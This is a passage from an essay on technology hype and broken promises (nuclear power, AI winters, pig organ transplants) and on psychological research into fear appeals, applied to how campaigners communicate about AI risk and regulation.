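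Ihde's call for balance cannot settle the matter either. If one engineer says a bridge is safe and another says it will collapse, we shouldn't conclude that it will probably sag. A speaker can also shift the middle by taking a more extreme position. Ihde's rules are most useful as advice about how to investigate a technology, by looking for trade-offs, following up early signs of harm and testing with many kinds of users. Someone who does this may find that the technology is about as dangerous as its harshest critics believe, or that it is safe.

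## Do unkept promises make people cynical?

Ihde objected to hype because it hides trade-offs. Other writers add that it destroys trust. For example, *When claims about science become edutainment, science loses*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, asserts that overblown claims undermine trust in science and scientists. This is plausible, but people can react to a broken promise in several ways, some of them much milder than cynicism.

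Suppose the makers of the breast scanner promised to end late diagnosis, and five years later doctors are still finding tumors late. One radiologist is disappointed with the product and goes back to reading scans herself, but she still believes what the company tells her about its other machines. Her colleague now distrusts the promoter and anything connected with it, so he ignores the company's next scanner even though an independent trial found that it works. A patient becomes cynical, deciding that everyone who praises a new technology is lying for money, and refuses another company's vaccine.

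Falling sales would be good evidence of disappointment. To show distrust, a researcher would have to give people the same claim with the same evidence, tell some of them that it came from the company that broke its promise, and find that those people believed it less. To show cynicism, the researcher would have to find that people's doubts extended to unrelated companies and technologies. The researcher would also have to compare people who had heard the original promise with people who hadn't, because a company can lose trust for many other reasons.

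### How promises work before they fail

A promise can change what people do long before anyone knows whether it will come true. Sociologists of expectations study who uses a forecast and for what, more than whether it is accurate. Harro van Lente described the basic pattern, the promise-requirement cycle, in his 1993 dissertation. Engineers say that a technique could solve an important problem. A funder believes them and pays for the work. The engineers then have to produce what they had only called possible, and their competitors start similar projects for fear of being left behind. By then, nobody involved can easily drop the technology.

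Moore's law stayed roughly true for decades, partly because chip companies planned their research around it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. He later changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Companies planned around it because each expected its rivals to meet it.

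Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* that people use promises to recruit allies, who then have obligations to one another. Joly says in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise attracts support when it offers to solve an urgent problem and comes from credible people. In the 1980s, for example, molecular biologists promoted genetically modified crops as an answer to world hunger and described conventional plant breeding as an old technology with little potential left. Once researchers had committed to modified crops, people with other ideas for improving farming found it hard to compete, whether or not their ideas were worse.

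Organizations that have made bold claims find it hard to acknowledge facts that contradict them, as Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon point out in *Technology hypes*. They also have little financial reason to be modest. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observe that entrepreneurs can profit as soon as a promise raises their company's share price, while investors, patients and governments usually bear the loss if it fails years later. So even if exaggeration destroys trust, the person who exaggerates may still benefit, because everyone else in the field shares the damage.

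### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known broken promise about technology is that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Ihde, following Edward Tenner, wrongly credited the phrase to the mathematician John von Neumann. The mistake may come from von Neumann's 1955 article in *Fortune*, which said that energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air". The Daily Star's *Will nuclear power ever be too cheap to meter?* reports that a BBC correspondent credited the phrase to Walter Marshall, a former head of Britain's electricity generating board.

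On September 16, 1954, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter." He also expected them to live far longer and to know of great famines only from history books.

Some defenders of nuclear power say that Strauss meant fusion, which nobody has yet turned into a source of electricity, rather than fission, which powers today's reactors. The AEC's fusion program was secret at the time, so he could not have mentioned it. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, rejects this explanation in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that the speech was about fusion, and Strauss's staff had proposed topics from the reactor program. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about the remark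 and about commercial power from "atomic piles", then a term for reactors. He repeated the forecast, compared electricity with water, which was also too cheap to meter, and said the day might be "close at hand". When he was free to discuss fusion in 1955, he called it a very distant prospect.

Strauss told the science writers that his predictions were his own, not the government's. The electricity industry didn't want the promise. The president of one Ohio utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even with free fuel, someone would have to pay for the power station and the wires. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called the idea a "delusion" and warned that it would make bills harder to explain to customers.

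In polls for most of the 1970s, more Americans favored building nuclear plants than opposed it. If this broken promise had turned them against nuclear power, they should have lost faith by then, as their bills kept coming. Opposition grew after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and an accident would have frightened people even if nobody had promised them cheap electricity.

High costs mattered more to people who had invested in reactors. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to build two nuclear plants, which it had since abandoned. Its investors had good reason to distrust later forecasts of reactor costs.

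Official secrecy and false reassurance also did damage, and Strauss had a part in that too. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat. Strauss told reporters that the boat must have been inside the danger zone, but it had been outside. One of the crew died a week after the speech to the science writers. Critics later accused the AEC of playing down the danger of fallout and of promoting the industry it was supposed to regulate, and Congress abolished the agency in 1974. Learning that officials had misled the public about radiation gave people a much better reason to doubt their honesty than still having to pay for electricity did.

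It seems likely that cost drove away utilities and investors, while accidents and false reassurances did more to turn the public against nuclear power. The phrase "too cheap to meter" became useful to critics afterward. Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, says that opponents of nuclear power often remind the public of it. Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, lists it with other failed promises, including the paperless office, internet democracy and more leisure from automation. His list shows that at least one critic drew a general lesson from several broken promises, but not that they made him a critic.

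### AI winters

Carrico also wrote that champions of AI had always been wrong when they expected it to arrive soon. In 1965, for instance, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. In his 1973 report, he said that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He thought they had underestimated how quickly problems become unmanageable as they grow. A program with ten options at each step has 100 sequences to consider after two steps and 10 billion after ten. Programs that solved puzzles in the laboratory were therefore no use for most real problems. Britain cut its support for AI, and serious research survived at only a few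 universities.

The US Defense Department also cut its AI spending in the 1970s, partly because projects such as speech recognition had disappointed it. But a 1969 law had required military-funded research to have a direct military purpose, so some basic AI research would have lost funding even if researchers had promised nothing.

By 1984 companies were spending heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned that expectations were too high and that disappointment would follow. The computer scientist Drew McDermott described a possible "AI winter" in which government funding would end, new companies would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Three years later the market for specialized AI computers collapsed,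 and the Defense Department cut its AI spending again. Many researchers did start calling their work "informatics" or "machine learning".

The change of names is good evidence of cynicism, because it would have been pointless if funders had judged each project on its merits. But the cynics were funders, executives and other scientists, who had paid for the promised work or competed with the people who made the promises, so we can learn little from the winters about what the public thought.

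The cynicism also didn't last. In 1983, ten years after Lighthill's report, the British government announced a £350 million computing program that included AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Japan had started an ambitious AI project the year before, and the British government was afraid of falling behind.

### After the hype

The consulting firm Gartner popularized the idea that every new technology goes through a "hype cycle", in which expectations rise to a peak, collapse into disillusionment and then recover as people find out what the technology is good for. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for this curve in Gartner's own databases and found that the reports did not fit it consistently. The science policy scholar Arie Rip called the model a "folk theory".

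*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) is the most direct test of whether disappointment follows a standard course. It compared internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the hypes differed greatly in shape. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on the relation between expectations at different levels. A researcher might expect a particular trial to succeed, gene therapy to become a normal treatment, and medicine to conquer inherited disease one day. A failed trial disproves the narrowest expectation but may leave the others untouched. The broadest ones are almost impossible to disprove because nobody sets a date for them.

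Disappointment with one technology sometimes spreads to the broader hopes behind it. According to Joly, the failure of early gene therapy led both scholars and the US Food and Drug Administration to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole. Disappointment with fuel cells that power buildings mostly didn't spread in this way. Press coverage of them in German-speaking countries peaked in 2001 and then fell sharply, but development work largely continued because people still believed that the world needed cleaner and less centralized energy. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, found that organizations involved in the same hype reacted differently when it ended.

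Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, report that after ten years of hype, hydrogen researchers struggled to get money, especially from private investors, and blamed their own earlier exaggeration. The researchers may have been right, although investors had other reasons to be careful after the 2008 financial crisis. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) adds that the damage was greatest where people had not used the years of hype to set up stable institutions and secure long-term commitments.

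None of these cases shows what happens to the beliefs of people who hoped for the technology. Brown and Michael came closer with interviews about xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. In the early 1990s, new ways to alter pigs' genes made it seem that surgeons would soon have an unlimited supply of organs. One British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. A researcher recalled colleagues talking as if everyone would automatically get a pig's heart at fifty. Then the human immune system turned out to have several more ways to reject the organs, and many researchers left the field.

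Brown and Michael asked people who had lived through this what they thought of the new hope, stem cells. A biotechnology researcher at the institute that had cloned Dolly the sheep said stem cells would run into the same "brick walls", because scientists who need money are under pressure to exaggerate. A kidney surgeon admitted he had not foreseen how long xenotransplantation would take, but he expected stem cells to move quite quickly. He thought it was unnatural to put a pig's kidney into a human, but not to grow human cells. The chair of a national kidney patients' organization said patients, too, now thought stem cells had overtaken animal organs.

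The patients had waited years for a product that never came. They were disappointed with it but did not become cynical about medical research, and they transferred their hopes to the next promise. The researcher whose disappointment did extend beyond one product had seen from the inside how people make such promises. The interviews were too few to show how common either reaction is, but we would expect the opposite pattern if broken promises mainly made the public cynical.

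Both camps were also partly wrong about pig organ transplants. In 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a kidney from a genetically edited pig into a living patient, and larger trials have followed. A promise that looks broken may still be fulfilled thirty years late.

### Experiments on exaggeration and trust

Universities often exaggerate their findings. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* describes an earlier study of British universities' press releases from 2011. A third or more gave stronger advice, or made stronger claims about causes or about humans, than the scientific articles they were based on. The exaggerated releases were no more likely to get into the news, so the universities were risking their reputations for little gain. But the study didn't measure whether readers trusted scientists less as a result.

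Experiments that measure trust have mostly found that wording alone does little to change it. In *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, researchers randomly assigned people to read either a post that only described a finding or one that also said what should follow from it. They expected the second version to lower trust, but average trust in science was 3.72 in both groups, and the scientist's credibility didn't suffer either. In *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, Torres Vera describes a 2022 study by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke in which calling research "certain" or "uncertain" also made little difference, though readers considered researchers more objective when the researchers themselves disclosed the uncertainty.

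A scientist's apparent character seems to matter more. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (2024), Koetke, Schumann and colleagues ran five studies with 2,034 people and found that participants trusted scientists more when the scientists seemed willing to admit the limits of their knowledge. In *Facets of Trust in Science*, Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues surveyed 564 Austrians and concluded that researchers can seem ethical and competent even when their results are inconsistent.

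Forgetting may protect promoters too. In *Trusting but forgetting impressive science*, Pfänder, de Rouilhan and Mercier found in two experiments with 696 people in Britain that impressive findings made people trust the scientists more. They propose that this trust remains after people have forgotten the findings. If the same is true of promises, an impressive forecast could win a company lasting trust from people who later forget the forecast and so never notice that it failed.

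These experiments test how a claim sounds, so they can't show what happens when it fails. Even *The hype effect*, an experiment about AI hype, has this limit. Its 622 American participants each watched one of ten news videos about self-driving cars or finance, which varied in how much they exaggerated. To study a broken promise, the researchers would have had to come back years later, when the viewers could see whether the cars had arrived.

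The nearest substitute is a set of experiments in which people learn about past failures. In *No Replication, No Trust?* (2020), Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich told participants that researchers had often failed to get the same results when they repeated psychology experiments. People who learned this trusted psychology less. Explaining the failures, or describing reforms meant to prevent them, did not clearly restore their trust. This supports part of the argument about hype, that people trust a profession less when they are told plainly that many of its claims have failed. But few people get such a clear account of failed promises about technology, and the experiments didn't test whether the distrust spread from psychologists to other experts, such as engineers.

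### Kept and unkept promises about AI

AI now offers a different test, because some forecasts about it have proved too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with excellent forecasting records how likely it was that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average they said 2.3 percent, and specialists said 8.6 percent. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. Other forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none by then.

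Economic promises have been kept less well. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change how much companies produce. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37 percent.

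Software is a good place to look for the missing effect, because programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but increased software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. With the full 180 percent increase, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, and faster coding doesn't speed up those steps by the same amount.

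Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, would expect such a delay, so on their view these promises are late rather than broken. A worker or investor who planned around a promised date may not care about the difference.

Americans became warier of AI in the same years that the systems met or beat forecasts. If people distrusted AI companies only because the companies fail to deliver, trust should have grown. Someone who blames unkept promises could answer that most people don't follow how AI does in mathematics competitions. They judge it by whether it has made them better off, and for many it hasn't.

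That answer is partly persuasive, but it leaves out people who fear that the promises will come true. If a company announces that its product will soon do most office work, an accountant may believe the claim and trust the company less because of it. Each new success is evidence that the company is competent, but not that it cares what happens to her. Unkept promises would be a good explanation of distrust if people came to trust AI companies more once AI raised earnings and wages, but a poor one if the people whose jobs AI had taken over trusted those companies least.

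## Does fear move people to act?

An accountant who believes that AI will take her job might write to her representative, retrain, or stop reading the news. Jonas hoped that people who learned to fear for the future would find the courage to protect it, and Anders hoped they would protest in the streets. Critics of alarm expect frightened people to panic or give up. For more than seventy years, psychologists have tested how people respond to fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change what people think or do.

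### Toothbrushes and tetanus

Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach ran the first well-known experiment, published in 1953 as *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*. They divided 200 first-year students at a Connecticut high school into four groups of 50. Three groups heard different versions of a fifteen-minute illustrated lecture on dental care, all with the same advice about brushing. The most frightening version showed diseased mouths and warned that infections could spread and cause paralysis, kidney damage or blindness. The mildest contained little about anything worse than cavities. The fourth group heard a lecture about the human eye.

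The frightening lecture changed the students' habits least, even though it worried them most. Janis and Feshbach asked the students about their brushing a week before the lecture and a week after, then subtracted the share who had moved away from the advice from the share who had moved toward it. The difference was 36 percentage points for the mild lecture, 22 for the middle one and 8 for the frightening one. They suggested that people who are still frightened when a message ends want to ignore it or play it down.

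In later experiments, most researchers found that more frightening messages usually persuaded people at least as well as milder ones, although the idea that strong fear backfires had become popular.

In a 1965 study, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students either a frightening or a milder version of a booklet urging them to get a tetanus shot. Some students also received a map showing the health center and a suggestion to work out when they could go. About 28 percent of the students with the map and the plan got the shot, compared with 3 percent of the others. The frightening booklet strengthened students' intentions to get the shot but didn't change how many did. The plan had little effect on students who had read no booklet about the danger. So people needed both some reason to worry and a clear idea of what to do next, and extra fear did not make up for the lack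 of a plan.

### Controlling the danger or the fear

Leventhal later proposed that a frightened person has two separate problems, the danger and the unpleasant feeling. The communication scholar Kim Witte developed this idea into the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992).

In Witte's model, people who receive a warning first appraise the threat by judging how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If either seems low enough, they stop paying attention. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and then appraise efficacy, which means judging whether the recommended response would work and whether they are able to carry it out.

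People who think they can deal with the threat try to control the danger, usually by following the advice. People who think they can't do anything about it try to control their fear instead, which makes them feel better but no safer. They may avoid the subject, deny that the danger is real or get angry with whoever warned them.

Suppose a campaign group writes to voters, asking each to phone an undecided representative about a bill that would require outside experts to test the most powerful AI systems before release. The letter could combine high or low threat with high or low efficacy.

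| Threat and efficacy | What the letter tells voters | Reaction that Witte's model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| High threat, high efficacy | Within a few years AI could help someone start a deadly epidemic, which would reach this town too. Testing can find the flaw in time. The bill is two votes short, and the number to call is below. | The voter calls. |
| High threat, low efficacy | The danger is the same. Companies will probably evade the law, and representatives rarely listen to callers. | The voter throws the letter away and decides that the writers are cranks. |
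| Low threat, high efficacy | AI systems sometimes get train times wrong. Testing would fix this, the bill is two votes short, and the number to call is below. | The voter may agree but doesn't bother to call. |
| Low threat, low efficacy | AI systems sometimes get train times wrong, and the law probably wouldn't help. | The voter forgets the letter. |

The two frightening letters describe the same danger, so their different results would come entirely from what they tell voters about responding to it. A campaigner who gets no calls after sending the second letter might wrongly conclude that she hadn't frightened people enough.

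Convincing people that their actions will work is harder in politics than in a clinic. Nearly everyone can make a phone call, but a voter may doubt that one call will change a representative's mind, that the law would make AI safer if it passed, or that foreign companies would obey it. The voter also needs to believe that enough other people will call, whereas a tetanus shot protects a student whatever other students do.

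80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* is a real-world message with high threat and high efficacy. The nonprofit, which gives career advice and campaigns about the dangers of AI, tells readers who fear an AI catastrophe that the US government could easily stop a race toward superintelligence if this were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and a handful of factories make the machines they need. It admits that each person has only a modest effect, but argues that politicians are very afraid of public opinion. It then lists things to do, starting with candid conversations with friends, and tells readers to "Pick one and start this week."

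Readers have to judge whether such assurances are true. Stopping a race between countries may be much harder than 80,000 Hours suggests. Witte's model predicts that people will act if they believe a response will work, even if it won't, so a campaigner who follows the model has a reason to exaggerate the response's effectiveness as well as the danger. Jonas similarly wondered whether leaders might have to tell people a noble lie.

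The model is also hard to disprove. Witte says that people give up on dealing with the danger when they perceive more threat than efficacy, but she offers no common scale for comparing the two. If a warning fails, a supporter of the model can always say afterward that it contained too much threat or too little efficacy.

### The average effect of a fear appeal

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined decades of experiments in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis covering 248 independent samples and 27,372 people. They compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a less frightening message or none, looking at attitudes, intentions and behavior together.

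The average effect of fear appeals was 0.29 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small to moderate. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who received the fear appeal would score higher about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the appeal had no effect.

Fear appeals worked better when they described a severe harm that could happen to the audience, and when they recommended something people do once, such as getting screened, rather than something they have to keep doing. The average effect was 0.43 when a fear appeal included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, but increasing fear beyond a moderate level added little.

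This is good evidence that frightening people isn't generally useless or harmful. It is weaker evidence about political warnings, because most of the experiments concerned health, and many of the researchers measured attitudes or intentions soon after people had read the message. A smoker who learns that smoking causes cancer can protect herself by quitting, but someone who learns that AI might cause a catastrophe can't protect herself alone.

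The experiments without efficacy statements also may not have left people feeling helpless. Smokers know they can try to quit, even when a warning doesn't mention it. The effect of 0.21 therefore applies to messages that don't mention a response, and may not apply to people who believe no response exists.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok came closer to testing that in a 2013 meta-analysis. They included only experiments in which researchers varied both threat and efficacy and measured behavior. They found that a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high, as Witte predicted. But very few experiments met their conditions, so this result is much less certain than the overall average.

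### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison with AI than tooth decay is, because one person's effort makes almost no difference to it. For their 2009 article *"Fear Won't Do It"*, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole used interviews, group discussions and sorting tasks to ask people in Britain which pictures made climate change seem important and which made them feel able to do something about it.

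O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole found that pictures of floods, drought and suffering made climate change seem important but left people feeling powerless. Pictures of ordinary measures, such as saving energy at home, made people feel more able to act but did less to make the issue seem important. They concluded that fear attracts attention but generally doesn't lead to personal engagement.

Their title overstates their findings. They studied small numbers of people and recorded how pictures made the participants feel, not what the participants did afterward. A campaigner could also follow Witte's model and use both kinds of picture, first the flood and then the insulation.

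Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger trial, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned people to a control group or one of eleven short exercises and messages. One message gave facts about the effects of climate change in the gloomy style common in the news. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a task that paid for planting trees.

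Of the eleven approaches, the gloomy message raised people's willingness to share information the most, by 12.1 percent. But it reduced tree planting. Participants could plant up to eight trees, each by searching a screen of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. None of the eleven approaches led people to plant more trees than the control group did.

People who had just read a gloomy text may simply have had less patience left for a dull task than the control group, so the results don't establish that gloom makes people post instead of work. The post they could share also included a tip about eating less meat and dairy, so the researchers had offered them an easy response to the danger. Sharing it took a second or two, while the tree task required concentration.

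In the exercise that raised support for climate policies the most, participants wrote a letter to a child they knew, to be read in adulthood, about what they were doing to protect the planet. The exercise used no frightening facts, and support rose by 2.6 percent. It resembles Jonas's second duty, to make ourselves feel something for people who will live after us, and perhaps it worked because participants were writing to someone they already cared about.

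Using stronger language seems to do even less than presenting more frightening facts. Bruine de Bruin and Sinatra (2026), in *To get Americans to care about climate change*, report that phrases such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" didn't help in a large survey and may have done harm. Van der Linden and O'Boyle (2026), in *Climate doom may discourage climate action*, are most concerned about the message that nothing can be done, which in Witte's terms combines high threat with no efficacy.

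### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

A master's student at Oxford ran one of the first experiments to compare emotional appeals about an AI catastrophe, and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Johanna. Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, funded the experiment. The post offers advice to people who communicate about those risks, though the student was not running a campaign.

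The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. A control group read no article about AI risk. The other three each read an article explaining that powerful AI systems might lead to catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. The fearful article described only the risks. The hopeful article also described promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article began with fear and moved toward hope.

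| Outcome | Article with the highest score | What the statistics support |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fearful | The fearful article raised it most, followed by the mixed and then the hopeful one. |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Hopeful | All three articles raised support, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fearful | Fearful feelings went with more support and hopeful feelings with less. |
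| Intention to read or talk about AI risk | Fearful and hopeful | Both raised it a little. |

Participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2 percent chose 7, compared with 9 percent of those who had read the fearful article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people in one group of 300 and about 27 in the other. The fearful article also cut the share who chose 1 to a third of the control group's.

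Support for AI regulation didn't differ significantly between the three articles, so the experiment doesn't establish the claim, made in an automatic summary on the forum, that the hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation." People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read. The hopeful article did well at least partly because readers found it more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work. Its results therefore aren't evidence that feeling hopeful makes people want regulation.

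This fits Witte's model, since the hopeful article described efforts to deal with the danger and the fearful one didn't. But this difference means the student varied efficacy together with emotion, so nobody can tell from the averages which mattered. The fearful article raised support for regulation even though it described no solution, which counts against the idea that people always turn away from a threat when nobody offers a way to deal with it.

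The evidence about emotions and credibility is weaker than the evidence from comparing the articles. The student randomly assigned which article people read, but not how they felt about it, so someone who already favored regulation may have been more inclined to call it effective and to find the article credible. There was also only one article of each kind, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, pointed out, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. The student admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the findings with caution.

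A pause and a regulator probably appeal to different feelings because they rest on different assumptions about the danger. The student compared the proposed regulator with the US agency that approves drugs, and people can want such an agency while looking forward to new drugs. Stopping work for six months makes more sense to someone who thinks things are going badly wrong.

### Extinction against jobs and children

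A warning of extinction may be better than nothing, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners would do better to talk about something else. They surveyed 1,063 American adults over two days in October 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they want the public to demand stronger AI laws. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

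Researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, and chose the message most likely to make them do something, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

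This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show how many people each message would move to act. Respondents had to choose a best and a worst message in every question, even if they would sign every petition or none. The low rank of existential risk is therefore compatible with the Oxford result that articles about catastrophe raise support for regulation. The Oxford student compared a message about catastrophe with no message, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared it with messages about jobs and children.

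Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message can make the whole theme look weak. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one message, in which someone described AI as a good therapist that had made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, the middle of the scale.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI.

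The first explanation fits their own results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and the discussion groups that accompanied the survey repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, yet neither subject put people off. The explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. *Many Labs 4* (2022), a large replication attempt, failed to reproduce the theory's best-known effect.

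The third explanation is more plausible. A parent can picture a child who spends too long with a chatbot, but nothing in the parent's own life or the lives of people they know resembles a takeover by AI. Trippenbach and colleagues recognize that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, may be an exception, because they think it influenced both public opinion and policy. They reply that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, people can respond to a warning of mass death once they have something to compare it with.

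Their discussion groups also showed a problem with jobs as the winning theme. People cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected this concern with politics, and they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs might therefore rank first but lead people to retrain rather than protest. In Witte's terms, they would be controlling the danger, but not in the way the campaigners want.

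*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes from the FrameWorks Institute, another organization that helps advocates choose their words. Its researchers listed ways to talk about AI, including metaphors and appeals to values, asked experts and project partners which were apt and usable, and then tested them. Their choice of messages therefore reflected what advocates were willing to say. FrameWorks recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. That is sensible if it means telling people they can still influence the outcome, since nobody has a reason to act against an inevitable harm.

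### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, published a randomized trial in March 2026 that comes closer to testing action. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. They combined measures of willingness to act into an index on which the most motivating harm scored 100.

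Harm to the environment scored highest. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The index ranks the harms and gives some idea of the gaps between them, but extinction's score of 14 does not mean that it moved 14 percent of the people who read about it, or a seventh as many people as the environment did. The petition figure combines all participants, so it shows that many people will sign after reading about harm from AI, but not which harm persuades the most people to sign.

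The lab wants its research to be useful to campaigners. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on the charitable funding site Manifund, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigns could use immediately and advice for at least two advocacy groups. It also studies climate campaigns, its founder worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, and the Climate Emergency Fund is one of its donors. These ties are relevant because the text about the environment did best in the trial. Random assignment and a registered plan made it harder to steer the analysis, but the researchers still chose and wrote the texts.

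Participants who felt angry were more willing to act, and no other emotion predicted action, although the debate has mostly been about fear and hope. The lab expected this result. In an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it put grievances, and the anger that goes with them, first among five ingredients that decide whether a movement catches on.

Anger usually needs someone to blame. Residents who learn that a company plans to take their water for a data center know whom to oppose and where the next meeting is. Someone who reads that a future AI system might kill everyone has no such opponent, because the system doesn't exist yet and the people trying to build it say they are worried too. But the researchers didn't assign anger at random, and people already inclined to protest may also be quicker to get angry.

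Anger may also explain why the people who worry most about a danger are not always the ones who act on it. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001) that fearful people judged risks to be greater, while angry people judged them to be smaller. A campaign that makes people angry might therefore bring more of them to a meeting while leaving them less worried about the danger.

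In the two surveys that ranked harms, jobs came first in the United States but did only moderately well in Britain. Differences between the countries and the questions may explain this, and the American survey had no message about the environment. Extinction came last in both surveys. Two groups of researchers found this using different texts and methods, so it probably isn't just an effect of wording. The environment came first in Britain, but in only a single trial.

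### Worry, support and action

Many of these results seem to conflict only because the researchers measured different things. A frightening text can easily raise worry, because readers only have to believe that the danger is real. To support a law, they also have to think it would reduce the danger. To sign a petition, they have to think signing is worth a minute of their time, and to spend an evening at a meeting, they have to care about this more than anything else they could do that evening.

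A fearful article can worry more people than a hopeful one but lead fewer to support a law. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people read a fearful article about AI and another 1,000 read a hopeful one. After reading the fearful article, 600 people decide that AI is a serious danger, and a quarter of them think a proposed law would help, so the law gains 150 supporters. After reading the hopeful article, only 400 decide that the danger is serious, but half of them think the law would help, so it gains 200 supporters. Which article a researcher would recommend therefore depends on whether they measured worry or support.

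Some people may support restricting a technology without thinking about whether the restriction would work. In experiments on the affect heuristic, reading about a technology's risks also made it seem less useful, and someone who sees little use in a technology expects to lose little if it is restricted. People can come to support a ban or a pause this way more easily than a complicated law on testing, and they only need to give their opinion.

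A campaigner should therefore decide what she wants people to do before she asks whether fear works. If she wants them to take a danger seriously, describing it frankly will probably help. If she wants them to make phone calls, she also has to give them a number and a good reason to think that calls matter. What people say they would do is an unreliable guide to what they will do. In the tetanus experiment, the frightening booklet strengthened students' intentions but did not get more of them to the clinic.

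### One text and years of exposure

In nearly all these experiments, people read one text and answered questions soon afterward. Outside the laboratory, people hear about AI for years from journalists, companies, films, colleagues and their children. Those years of exposure could have a larger or smaller effect than a single text, or even the opposite effect.

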